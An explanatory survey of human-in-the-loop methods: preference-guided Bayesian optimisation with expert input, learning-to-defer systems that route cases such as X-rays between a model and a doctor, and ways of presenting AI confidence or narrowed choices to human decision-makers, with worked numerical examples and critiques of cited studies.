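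*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) describes how to add a person's priorities to an optimiser. The procedure alternates between trials, which show how well an option meets each aim, and questions, in which the decision-maker compares two sets of results. Her answers train a model of her utility, which guides the next trials. Questions about known results take only her time, but when engineers tune a machine's controller by comparison, as in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026), each question can require two new experiments.

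Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, used chemists' comparisons of molecules to search for drugs. Chemists want a molecule that binds strongly to a target protein, dissolves well and is not toxic, but they find it hard to write down the right balance between these properties. The system, CheapVS, starts by measuring how strongly a small random sample of molecules binds to the target. Chemists compare pairs of molecules by their properties, and a model turns their answers into a utility function. Another model predicts how strongly the remaining molecules bind. The system then measures the most promising ones, asks chemists to compare pairs of top candidates, and repeats the cycle.

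CheapVS assumes that chemists make mistakes, especially when two molecules are about equally good, so one odd answer does not invalidate its model of their preferences. The probability that a chemist prefers the first molecule is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its utility minus the utility of the second. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

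The researchers searched a library of 100,000 molecules for known drugs that act on either of two proteins. After screening 6% of the library, CheapVS had found up to 16 of the 37 drugs for one protein and 37 of the 58 for the other. Random screening would have found about two for the first protein and three or four for the second. CheapVS also did better when it used several properties than when it used binding strength alone. That comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the chemists' answers and how much came from the extra properties. Finding known drugs is also easier to score than finding new ones.

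### Inconsistent and steered preferences

When a person's priorities change, a model that treats their contradictory answers as mistakes will infer the wrong preferences. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes* instead assumes that the answers come from several sets of priorities, which may belong to one person in different contexts or to different people. It then looks for options with the highest expected utility across all of them.

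This average can hide a disagreement. Suppose the ward has two managers, one with a weight of 0.1 on overtime and one with a weight of 1. The first would choose schedule A and the second would choose C. Their average weight of 0.55 selects B, which is neither manager's first choice. B may be a fair compromise between two people. But if the two weights belong to one manager in quiet and busy months, B is wrong in every month, and the software should prompt the manager to specify whether the month is quiet or busy.

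The way a system asks for preferences can also influence the answers. CheapVS draws its pairs from molecules that already score well, which saves the chemists' time. But if the model wrongly gives a whole family of molecules low scores, the chemists will rarely be able to correct it. *Comparative Explanations* (2025) describes a system that asks for 32 comparisons in a run and shows an explanation beside each pair. The explanation may help a manager notice that one schedule has far more night shifts, or it may lead her to give night shifts more importance than she otherwise would. In the second case, the system would learn a priority that it had helped to create. A simple check is to repeat some pairs later, without the explanation or in the reverse order, and count how often the answer changes.

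### Experts who suggest or veto trials

Besides knowing which results they want, experts may also know something about which options will work. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains that an expert can reject or replace the proposed trial at every step, or only when the model is uncertain or several proposals look equally good. But experts can be wrong, and *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier methods for assuming that users' knowledge is free of error.

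*Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Xu, Adachi and colleagues, 2024) presents COBOL, an algorithm designed to limit the damage from bad advice. In each round, it generates one proposal from the trial results alone and another that also reflects the expert's past answers. It uses the second proposal only if the results so far do not rule it out as the best option and it is not much less informative than the first. If the algorithm cannot predict the expert's opinion of that proposal, it asks her to accept or reject it, and it generates a new proposal if she rejects it.

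The researchers prove that the algorithm asks the expert fewer questions per round, on average, as the rounds continue. They also prove a "no-harm" guarantee: even if the advice is always bad, the algorithm approaches the best option at the same long-run rate as it would without advice. The guarantee does not cover each individual trial. With the recommended settings, the bound on total losses is 1.25 times as large as without an expert.

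Four battery researchers took part in a test of COBOL on electrolytes, the materials that carry charge inside a battery. On two familiar types, COBOL found good mixtures faster than every method it was compared with. On two new types, the experts' choices were worse than random. Methods that relied heavily on their advice did poorly, while COBOL did about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The experts had labelled 50 random mixtures beforehand, and a model fitted to those labels replaced their judgement of proposals during the runs, so the test does not show how experts would react to results as they came in.

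A more recent system gives the expert a choice in every round. In *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026) worked with physicists who use lasers to compress fuel pellets, at facilities that allow 5 to 10 shots a day on a few days a year. The team trained a surrogate model on related simulations, while two physicists compared 100 pairs of laser pulses in about an hour. All the pulses came from a range that experts considered promising. In each round, the system proposed and explained two pulses, one based on the surrogate alone and one that also reflected these comparisons, and the physicists chose between them.

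The system reached the best pulse in 4 trials, against 9 for the other methods. The paper calls this a 44% improvement, but the reduction is 56%. The shots were simulated and repeated with five random starts. The researchers changed the simulator's physics between training and testing to imitate the gap between simulation and reality, but this is a milder test than using a real laser. In further tests with deliberately bad guidance about where to look, the system still matched, on most tasks, a leading method that uses no human input. Much of its advantage may therefore come from the surrogate model rather than the physicists.

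The physicists' influence also declines on a fixed schedule. If the surrogate and the preference model are equally uncertain, the preference model has about 48% of the weight in the first round, 28% in the fourth and 8% in the tenth. This makes sense if experts help most at the start. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) cites a study of chip manufacturing that found they do. But the schedule is the same whether the experts are right or wrong. As their weight shrinks, the two proposals become more alike, so the physicists still choose in every round, but their choice makes less difference.

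COBOL also does not give the expert a full veto. She rejects a trial when she thinks it is not worth running, but the algorithm can run the proposal that is based only on trial results without asking her. That is reasonable when a bad trial only wastes a week. But if she rejects a mixture because it could catch fire, the laboratory needs a hard constraint that removes such mixtures from the search.

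## Which cases should the machine pass to a person?

COBOL queries its expert about a proposal only when it cannot predict her opinion, which saves her time. A system that handles a steady stream of cases can also decide some itself and pass the rest to a person, which researchers call algorithmic triage. Unlike a doctor who receives advice on every film, a doctor in such a system never sees the films that the machine handles itself.

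### From abstaining to deferring

In the oldest version, called rejection learning, a model abstains when it is unsure. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a fixed penalty c, the model answers only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − c. When c is 0.2, for example, the model answers if it is at least 80% sure. In a variant called selective classification, instead of setting a penalty, developers limit the share of cases on which the model may abstain. Neither version takes account of who decides the case next, if anyone does. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that the fallback may be a default system or no automated action.

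Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which developers train the model and the routing rule together, using records of the person's own decisions. The model either answers or passes the case to a person, who may have information that the model lacks, such as the results of further tests. In the formula that training minimises, the person's loss on each case replaces the fixed penalty for abstaining used in rejection learning. They prove that learning to defer reduces to rejection learning when the person's loss is the same on every case. A doctor's loss rarely is, because some films are much harder to read than others.

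### The routing rule

The machine should pass a case to a person when her expected loss plus the cost of her time is lower than the machine's expected loss. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the cost of passing a case at β, the fixed cost of consulting the expert, plus α, the cost of her error, if she is wrong.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 films, 700 routine and 300 difficult. The machine is right on 95% of the routine films and 70% of the difficult ones. The doctor is right on 88% and 85%, respectively.

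| Who reads the films | Routine films right | Difficult films right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine reads all | 665 | 210 | 875 |
| Doctor reads all | 616 | 255 | 871 |
| Machine reads routine films, doctor reads difficult ones | 665 | 255 | 920 |

Passing 300 films to the doctor results in 45 more correct readings than using the machine alone, an average of 0.15 per film passed. This is worthwhile if her time per film costs less than 15% of what an error costs. The machine should keep the routine films even if her time is free, because it reads them better than she does.

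The doctor's accuracy on difficult films may fall if she sees nothing else. If it falls to 75%, she gets 225 of them right, and the total number of correct answers is 890. Routing still beats the machine alone, but the hospital gains only one correct answer for every 20 films she reads, instead of one for every six or seven. Passing films to her is worthwhile only if her time on each film costs less than 5% of what an error costs. If her accuracy fell below 70%, routing would be worse than leaving everything to the machine.

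### Why low confidence is a poor guide

A simpler rule would pass the doctor every film where the machine's confidence is low. In the example, this gives the right answer, but only because the doctor is good at the difficult films. If she were right on 65% of them, the rule would still give her all 300, and the total would fall to 860.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and is very inaccurate on the type without pigment. If the doctor is even less accurate on that type, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. For an illness that the doctor knows well, the model should pass the case to the doctor even when it is fairly confident.

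Ordinary confidence also ignores how bad each error is. With the doctor's 1% threshold, the X-ray tool recommends treatment for a patient at 50% and for one at 5%. The expected loss is 0.5 false alarms for the first patient and 0.95 for the second. A rule based on confidence would send the patient at 50% to a person first, although a second opinion could save more on the patient at 5%.

A model may also be confident when it shouldn't be. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical models that work with images and text, cites evidence that a model's tendency to abstain is almost unrelated to its accuracy, and that models rarely abstain when it matters clinically.

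### Training the model and the rule together

Madras and colleagues describe two ways to train a system that defers to a person. The simpler one sets two thresholds on an existing model's score. The system answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and passes the cases in between to a person. Developers choose the thresholds that give the best results for the whole system, including the person's decisions. This method treats two X-rays with the same score alike, even if the doctor would find one much easier to read than the other.

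The more flexible method trains a neural network with two outputs for each case, a probability of disease and a probability of passing the case on. The second output depends on the case itself as well as the probability of disease, so the network can learn which kinds of film the doctor reads badly. Madras and colleagues tested their methods on partly synthetic data, using simulated decision-makers instead of real people. These were accurate, strongly biased or inconsistent. Deferral improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system in these tests.

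Mozannar and Sontag treat "pass to the expert" as one more class that the model can predict. For the X-ray tool, the model would have three outputs, for pneumonia, no pneumonia and passing, which add up to one. Each training film needs a true diagnosis and the doctor's own reading. The loss on a film is

−ln(s_true) − ln(s_pass) if the doctor was right

−ln(s_true) if the doctor was wrong

where s_true is the output for the true diagnosis and s_pass is the output for passing. The model therefore has a reason to raise s_pass only on films like those the doctor reads correctly.

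If η is the probability of a diagnosis and P is the probability that the doctor is right, the loss is smallest when the output for that diagnosis is η/(1 + P) and the output for passing is P/(1 + P). On a difficult film with η = 0.70 for the likelier diagnosis and P = 0.85, the outputs are about 0.38 and 0.46, so the model passes the film to the doctor. On a routine film with η = 0.95 and P = 0.88, they are about 0.51 and 0.47, so the model answers. Choosing the largest output follows the routing rule when the doctor's time is free, and developers can add a cost for her time. Mozannar and Sontag call the loss "consistent", meaning that minimising it gives the best possible routing if the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

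Developers could instead train one model to diagnose and another to predict whether the doctor will be right, then compare the two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag show why this can fail with a simple model. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can only draw a straight boundary. The model will probably not separate the classes in either group if it is trained to fit both, but it can fit the smaller group well if the larger one is left to the expert. Training a small model for its intended use helps here, as it did with the weighted losses that Finocchiaro and colleagues tested. But a model specialised in this way may be poor at the cases it passes on, so the hospital would lack a good fallback when the doctor is away.

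### Few labels and different experts

Hospitals rarely have the data this training needs. Most films have only one reading, by whichever doctor was on duty, and many have no confirmed diagnosis. Suppose a doctor read 40 difficult films with known diagnoses and got 34 right (85%). A 95% confidence interval for her true accuracy runs from about 71% to 93%. If her true accuracy is at the low end, passing films to her would barely improve on the machine's 70%.

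Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, because people tend to show similar patterns of judgement. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists newer methods that use answers from only some of the experts on each training example, or that defer to experts who were not included in training.

Pooling has a drawback when experts differ, because the system then learns about an average doctor who may not exist. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested an algorithm that learns, as cases arrive, which expert suits each one. The researchers made three artificial experts from people's labels for small photographs, adding errors so that each was reliable in only four of the ten categories. The experts the algorithm chose were right much more often than those chosen by a simple baseline that picked one at random whenever the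 classifier's confidence was below 50%. The gap might be smaller among real doctors, whose strengths overlap more.

The same person's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system therefore uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers to decide whether to pass her the next case. It did better than standard deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts were again simulated.

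The system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it passes to her. If it stops passing cases to a tired doctor, it gets no new evidence of whether she has recovered. The hospital may also not learn the true diagnosis until days later, when her accuracy that morning is no longer useful for routing. Mou and colleagues therefore tested their system with delayed, incorrect and missing feedback.

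### Limited time for review

Even a good routing rule can pass on more cases than people have time to decide. Suppose the doctor can read only 150 of the 300 difficult films, and they are of two kinds:

| Kind of difficult film | Number | Machine right | Doctor right | Gain from passing all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 150 | 60% | 72% | 18 |
| Unusual anatomy | 150 | 80% | 98% | 27 |

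Passing on the films with the lowest machine confidence would send her the blurred ones, for a total of 893 correct readings. Sending her the films with unusual anatomy instead would bring the total to 902. When time is limited, the system should rank cases by how much the person is expected to improve the result. The hospital can increase the weight the routing rule gives to her time until the number of films passed on matches the number she can read. Here, any weight between 12% and 18% of the weight given to an error would select the right 150 films.

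A fixed penalty for passing a case to a doctor works badly if cases arrive unevenly, because a film that joins a long queue also delays the films behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) is part of a line of research on experts with such queues. The penalty should rise as the queue grows, so the same film might go to a doctor on a quiet morning but not on a busy one. The hospital should decide whether it accepts this difference or needs more doctors.

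Some cases have a deadline. For power grids, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Last Time To Decide", the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect at 14:30 and the remedy takes 10 minutes, someone has to act by 14:20. An operator who needs 15 minutes to study the problem must receive it by 14:05. Railway emergencies can also require a decision within minutes. Designers have to include these time limits in the routing rule and specify what happens if nobody responds. Otherwise the machine may pass on its hardest cases too late for anyone to act on them.

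### How people respond to deferred cases

Most of these methods assume that how a case reaches a person does not affect her accuracy on it. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found reasons to doubt this. They first showed that deferral changes the mix of cases a person sees. In a set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three common methods deferred 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. In a set of galaxy photographs, after the researchers removed many images of one class from the training data, that class rose from about half to about 90% of the images deferred by two of the methods.

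Next, 226 people without special training each classified 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some saw equal numbers of both, while others saw one class nine times as often as the other. Participants correctly classified 79% of smooth galaxies when smooth galaxies were rare, 72% when the classes were equal, and 62% when most galaxies were smooth. People apparently expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers, although the evidence for this explanation is exploratory.

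Overall accuracy was 75% with equal classes and 65% or 66% with unequal ones, about the same drop as in the example of the 1,000 films. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but accuracy clearly fell on whichever class was common. Radiologists might do better because they have experience with uneven mixes. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. They also cite a 2023 study in which people felt more capable and more satisfied with deferred cases than with randomly chosen ones.

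Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on experts. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states to decide on treatment from written descriptions of 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause the condition, alone or together, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions for every case.

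Each clinician decided three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The table shows results for the decisions where the model's prediction was marked for withholding.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Model defers |
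|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the incorrect predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians missed 11 more treatments for every 100 that patients needed. Under the 99-to-1 weighting, those 11 are as bad as 1,089 more false alarms.

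Clinicians had to confirm that deferral was not an opinion about the patient, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. They may also have focused on the conditions that had a visible prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession, so it does not show that experience solves the problem.

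Clinicians decided every case, so the experiment tested how people respond to a message, not a complete routing system. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which no hospital could do. A real system would hide some good predictions and show some bad ones. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference. Still, the study gives hospitals a good reason not to predict the results of deferral from how accurate doctors were without AI. Hospitals should measure doctors' accuracy again once the system is in use, especially the number of missed cases.

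### Who controls the outcome

The best argument for deferral as a form of human control is that it gives people time for the decisions where they make a difference. A doctor with 300 films can study each one for more than three times as long as a doctor with 1,000. She also makes the decisions on those films herself, often using facts that the machine does not have. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 radiologists and found that their diagnoses improved when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the researchers weighed diagnostic quality against the cost of radiologists' time, the best design gave most cases to the radiologist alone or to the AI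 alone. They calculated this from the experimental data and did not test the design in a hospital.

On the other hand, the doctor cannot override decisions on films she never sees, so whoever wrote the routing rule controls those decisions. In the example with 920 right answers, 35 of the 80 wrong answers are on routine films that only the machine read. The doctor would have made 84 errors on the routine films, so patients are still better off on average.

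Small changes to the rule can have large effects. The expected gain from having the doctor read a difficult film is 15% of the cost of an error, so she gets all 300 of these films if the cost of her time is set at 14%. If an administrator raises that figure to 16%, she gets none, though the hospital could still describe the system as one that defers to doctors.

The rule also depends on what counts as a right answer. The clinic discussed earlier used spending as a proxy for need. If a nurse there gives the place to the sicker patient but the records show that the other patient cost more, the training data will wrongly count her decision as an error. A deferral system trained on these data would learn not to pass her such cases, even though she is right about them. Learning to defer can therefore remove the human judgement that might have exposed a bad objective.

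A similar problem arises when the person is biased. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should pass her fewer of that group's cases. This could protect the patients, but it also takes authority away from the doctor based on an estimate she may never see. A hospital that wants this result should decide this openly and tell her, so she can dispute the estimate.

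People keep more control if the hospital sets the cost of a doctor's time, lists the kinds of case that always go to a doctor, and lets doctors open any film the machine has kept. It should also send doctors a random sample of those films without saying which they are. A 5% sample would add 35 films to the doctor's 300 and contain about two of the machine's errors. One sample is too small to measure the error rate, but after 20 batches the hospital would have about 35 errors to study. The sample would also show how well doctors read routine films, which the hospital could not learn from the deferred ones.

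## How should a machine advise someone who makes the final decision?

A hospital can divide its X-rays between a machine and a doctor, so that neither has to interpret the other's opinion. If the doctor instead decides every case with the machine's help, the hospital has to choose what the machine shows her. The usual choice is a calibrated probability, but this can mislead even a sensible doctor when she combines it with her own judgement.

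### How calibrated confidence can mislead

Suppose a doctor always estimates the chance that a treatment will help at either 40% or 60%. A machine with different information also gives either 40% or 60%. All four combinations are equally common, and the table shows how often the treatment helps in each.

| | Machine's confidence is 40% | Machine's confidence is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence is 40% | 10% | 70% |
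| Doctor's confidence is 60% | 70% | 50% |

The doctor and the machine are both calibrated, because the average in every row and column matches the predicted chance of success. If treating a patient gains 2 points when the treatment helps and loses 3 when it does not, treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 60%. The best policy is then to treat only when the doctor and the machine disagree. With 400 patients, 100 for each combination of predictions, this policy gains 100 points.

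Hardly any doctor would discover this policy. Treating patients when her confidence and the machine's are both 60% loses 50 points, even though it seems obvious that she should treat them if she treats when hers is 40% and the machine's is 60%. If she gives more weight to higher confidence, the best she can do is treat everyone except the patients for whom both estimates are 40%. That gains only 50 points, while following the machine alone gains nothing.

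These numbers are invented, but Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many such cases exist. They can occur because the machine's confidence, like the pneumonia score for young and old patients, is right only on average. Among patients for whom the doctor is equally confident, the treatment can help less often when the machine's confidence is higher. In this example, when the doctor's confidence is 60%, the treatment helps less often at a machine confidence of 60% than at 40%. The problem can remain even if a better model gives the exact probability based on everything it can observe, because the doctor may know things that it cannot observe.

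### Confidence alignment

Confidence alignment rules out such reversals. Let H be the person's confidence before she sees the machine's, B the machine's confidence, and Y = 1 the event that the outcome occurs. Alignment is perfect if

P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | H = h′, B = b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

An approximate version sets aside at most a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence, then allows the left side to exceed the right by up to α in the remaining cases. In the table, the largest violation is the drop from 70% to 50%, so α is 0.2.

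Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that, under perfect alignment, someone who gives more weight to higher confidence can follow the best policy. Under approximate alignment, her loss is at most a fixed multiple of α. This limit is loose. With the points used above, it allows a loss of 1.3 points per patient, while the actual loss is 0.125.

They also propose a remedy called multicalibration, which here means calibrating the machine separately at each level of the doctor's confidence. When her confidence is 40%, the machine would show 10% instead of 40% and 70% instead of 60%. When her confidence is 60%, it would show 70% instead of 40% and 50% instead of 60%. She could then treat whenever the displayed number is above 60% and gain the full 100 points.

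The hospital has to record the doctor's confidence before she sees the machine's, and it needs enough past outcomes at every level of her confidence. The method also changes what the machine's confidence means, because it now includes her own opinion. If she lowers it to reflect her doubts, she counts those doubts twice. If she follows it, she contributes only her stated confidence and her choice of threshold. The hospital should explain the method to its doctors.

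The first evidence came from existing data on 471 Americans who dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The machine's advice helped them on every task, but with it they did better than the machine alone only at recognising cities, where alignment was nearly perfect. This evidence is weak because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez asked readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

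### An experiment with cards

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) varied alignment within a single task, an online card game. They recruited 703 people, 302 of whom supplied data only for recalibrating the machine. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. She guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the whole pile and gave her confidence that it was red. She then saw the machine's confidence and could change her guess. The machine was calibrated by design, because for each confidence value it displayed, half the piles had a larger share of red cards than that value and half had a correspondingly smaller share.

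The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the least aligned group, players tended to see too few red cards when the pile had more red than the machine's confidence suggested, and too many when it had less. This moved their own confidence in the wrong direction just when they could have corrected the machine. A second group saw cards biased the opposite way, and a third saw an unbiased sample. A fourth group's cards were selected the same way as the least aligned group's, but the researchers recalibrated the machine at each of four levels of the players' confidence.

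| Cards that players saw | Machine's confidence | Largest alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the machine's confidence | Original | 0.20 |
| Biased towards the machine's confidence | Recalibrated | 0.12 |
| Biased away from the machine's confidence | Original | 0.10 |
| Unbiased | Original | 0.06 |

The researchers counted a guess as right if it matched the more common colour in the pile. When players' first guess was wrong, the share who ended up right was at least 15 percentage points higher in the two better aligned groups than in the least aligned group. Recalibration improved final guesses by about 2 points whether the first guess was right or wrong, but the evidence was strong only when the first guess was right.

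The 15-point difference probably overstates the effect of alignment. The groups saw different cards, so they differed in both alignment and the quality of the players' own information. Comparing only games with a wrong first guess removes part of this problem. Recalibration provides a cleaner test because the cards came from the same distribution. Its effect was small, although it left much of the misalignment in place.

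The theorem about unreachable policies also explains little of the result, because the best policy for a player who gives more weight to higher confidence was almost equally accurate in all groups, while the players' actual accuracy varied more between groups. Poor alignment may have hurt players mainly by making it harder to learn when to trust the machine.

### Learning when to trust the machine

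The same two researchers and Eleni Straitouri examined this kind of learning in a May 2026 paper, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. Under perfect alignment, the best policy has one threshold, b*(h), for each level h of the person's own confidence, and she acts when the machine's confidence is above it. A doctor with very low confidence might act only when the machine's confidence is above 80%, while a fairly confident one might act whenever it is above 30%. With four levels of her own confidence and ten of the machine's, a doctor has to learn four thresholds instead of the right action for each of 40 combinations.

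The paper's algorithm learns the thresholds from experience:

1. It notes the person's confidence and the machine's in the new case.
2. It takes all past cases in which her confidence was at the same level and calculates the average utility that each possible threshold would have produced.
3. It applies the best of these thresholds to the new case.
4. It records the outcome.

Suppose a doctor was unsure in six past cases. The machine's confidence was 20%, 40%, 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the treatment would have helped in the cases at 50%, 70% and 90%. A threshold between 40% and 50% would have given the right decision five times, and no other threshold would have done better. Every new outcome helps evaluate all the thresholds at once, so the algorithm learns quickly.

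The paper measures learning by regret, which is the utility lost over T cases compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Let |H| and |B| be the number of confidence levels that the person and the machine use. Without alignment, any learning method has expected regret of at least the order of √(|H|·|B|·T) on some problems. With perfect alignment, the algorithm's expected regret is at most of the order of √(|H|·T·log T), which doesn't depend on the number of machine levels. If √|H| is also small compared with log T, and the machine's possible values can be listed, the bound improves to √(T·log T), which doesn't depend on the number of levels the person uses either.

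These formulas omit constant factors, so they show how regret grows rather than how large it is. For four human levels, 100 machine levels and 10,000 cases, the formula without alignment gives 2,000 and the first formula with alignment gives about 610. With ten machine levels, the figure without alignment falls to about 630. Alignment should therefore help most when the machine reports its confidence in fine steps.

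The researchers tested the algorithm on the records of the card game and the four earlier tasks, running it 100 times on each with the cases in random order. It had lower regret than a method that learned every combination separately, except on the income task. Alignment was imperfect in every data set, but the algorithm only needs the outcome to become more likely as the machine's confidence rises when the person's confidence stays the same. The income data did not fit this pattern well. Two older algorithms that use the same pattern did about as well as the new one, which suggests that the advantage comes from alignment rather than from the new method. In every test the learner was a computer program using stored records, so the results do not show that people learn faster.

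The analysis also assumes that the decision-maker sees the outcome whatever she decides. This is realistic for a doctor who starts antibiotics and later gets the result of a culture, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. If a doctor's threshold for treatment is too high and she sees outcomes only for treated patients, she gets no evidence about the patients just below it and may never correct her mistake. The paper leaves open how much alignment helps in such cases.

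Advice that helps someone make a decision now may also train them poorly for later ones. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practised judging probabilities with one of three displays of the same AI, which was about 94% accurate, and then took a test without it. The study concludes that the display best calibrated to the model is not necessarily the best for human learning. A hospital that expects its doctors to sometimes work without the tool should also test their unaided judgement.

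### Short lists of answers

A machine can also offer a prediction set, which is a short list of answers for the person to choose from. The person then does not need to work out how far to trust a confidence value. A standard method called conformal prediction makes such lists and guarantees that they usually contain the right answer.

Suppose a hospital wants a list of possible diagnoses to include the right one for at least 90% of patients, and has 99 past patients with known diagnoses whom it did not use to train the model. It scores each of these patients as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis, then takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.85. For a new patient, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns 55% to pneumonia, 30% to heart failure and less than 15% to each other diagnosis, the doctor sees pneumonia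 and heart failure.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It is therefore among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time, and whenever it is, her true diagnosis is on the list. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists.

The guarantee is an average over patients, so the lists could include the right diagnosis for 95% of patients with common diseases and only 50% of those with a rare one. It also fails if new patients differ from the earlier ones. And it applies to the list rather than the doctor's decision. If she has to choose from lists that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, she can be right at most 90% of the time.

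The best length for a list of suggested diagnoses depends on how much easier a shorter list makes the doctor's choice. Suppose she is right for 75% of patients on her own. With lists that contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients, she might pick it in 88% of those cases, which would make her right for about 79% of patients overall. With shorter lists that contain it for only 80% of patients, she might pick it in 92% of those cases, but she would be right for only about 74% overall, which is worse than having no list.

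### Narrowing a series of actions

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, report that experts using earlier systems of this kind made more accurate predictions than either the experts or the classifier alone. They extended the idea to tasks in which each action affects the next situation. An AI agent scores every possible action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. An action with score q stays available if

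q + W ≥ 1 − ε

where ε sets how much choice the person has and W is a small random boost. (The best action is always available.) If ε is 1, she can choose anything. If ε is 0, she can usually choose only the agent's favourite. With scores of 1, 0.95, 0.88 and 0 and an ε of 0.1, she would normally have two options, and the boost would add the third about 5% of the time. Because of this randomness, average results change smoothly with ε, so a trial at one value also provides information about nearby values.

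The researchers use this smoothness to search for the best ε. Their algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals and tests the midpoint of each in several rounds of the task. It drops any interval whose average result is far below the best, halves the others, and tests the new midpoints more often. They prove that the gap between the chosen value and the best one shrinks as the number of trials grows.

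In a test of the system, 1,600 people each played ten games about a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. At every step, the player put out the fire on one burning tile, and the fire could then spread from the others. The system faded out the tiles the player could not choose. The reward was minus the number of tiles that caught fire. With ε near 0.1, players' average reward was about 30% higher than that of people playing without help and 2.3% higher than that of the AI agent playing alone.

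Most of the improvement over unaided play therefore came from the agent, and the players' choices added a little more. The researchers apparently chose the best ε from the same games in which they measured the gain, which could slightly exaggerate the gain. Private information is one of the main reasons to involve a person, but the players had none because the agent could see the whole board. A doctor's private information could make her choices more valuable, but it could also point to an option that the system has removed.

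One objection is that the system gains accuracy by taking away discretion. A doctor who must choose from three antibiotics has only limited control over the final decision, because whoever designed the scores has already ruled out the others. If the patient is allergic to all three and the machine's records omit the allergy, the doctor cannot choose another antibiotic even when she knows which one is right. She may still be responsible for what happens.

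The argument for the design is that people often use their discretion badly. The wildfire players did much worse when ε was 1, which gave them complete freedom. Restricting their choice also spared them from having to decide when to trust the agent, which is difficult. If the search finds the right ε, average results should be at least as good as those of the person or the agent alone, because the search can also choose the values of ε that leave the decision entirely to one or the other.

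That argument is convincing only if the reward measures what the decision-maker wants. If the reward is a poor proxy, such as spending, good decisions could lead the search to give people less choice, just as they could lead a deferral system to stop passing people cases. The search would also have to try values of ε that are too low, which is harmless in a game but could harm patients. For high-stakes uses, Straitouri and colleagues recommend extending the method to account for safety and fairness.

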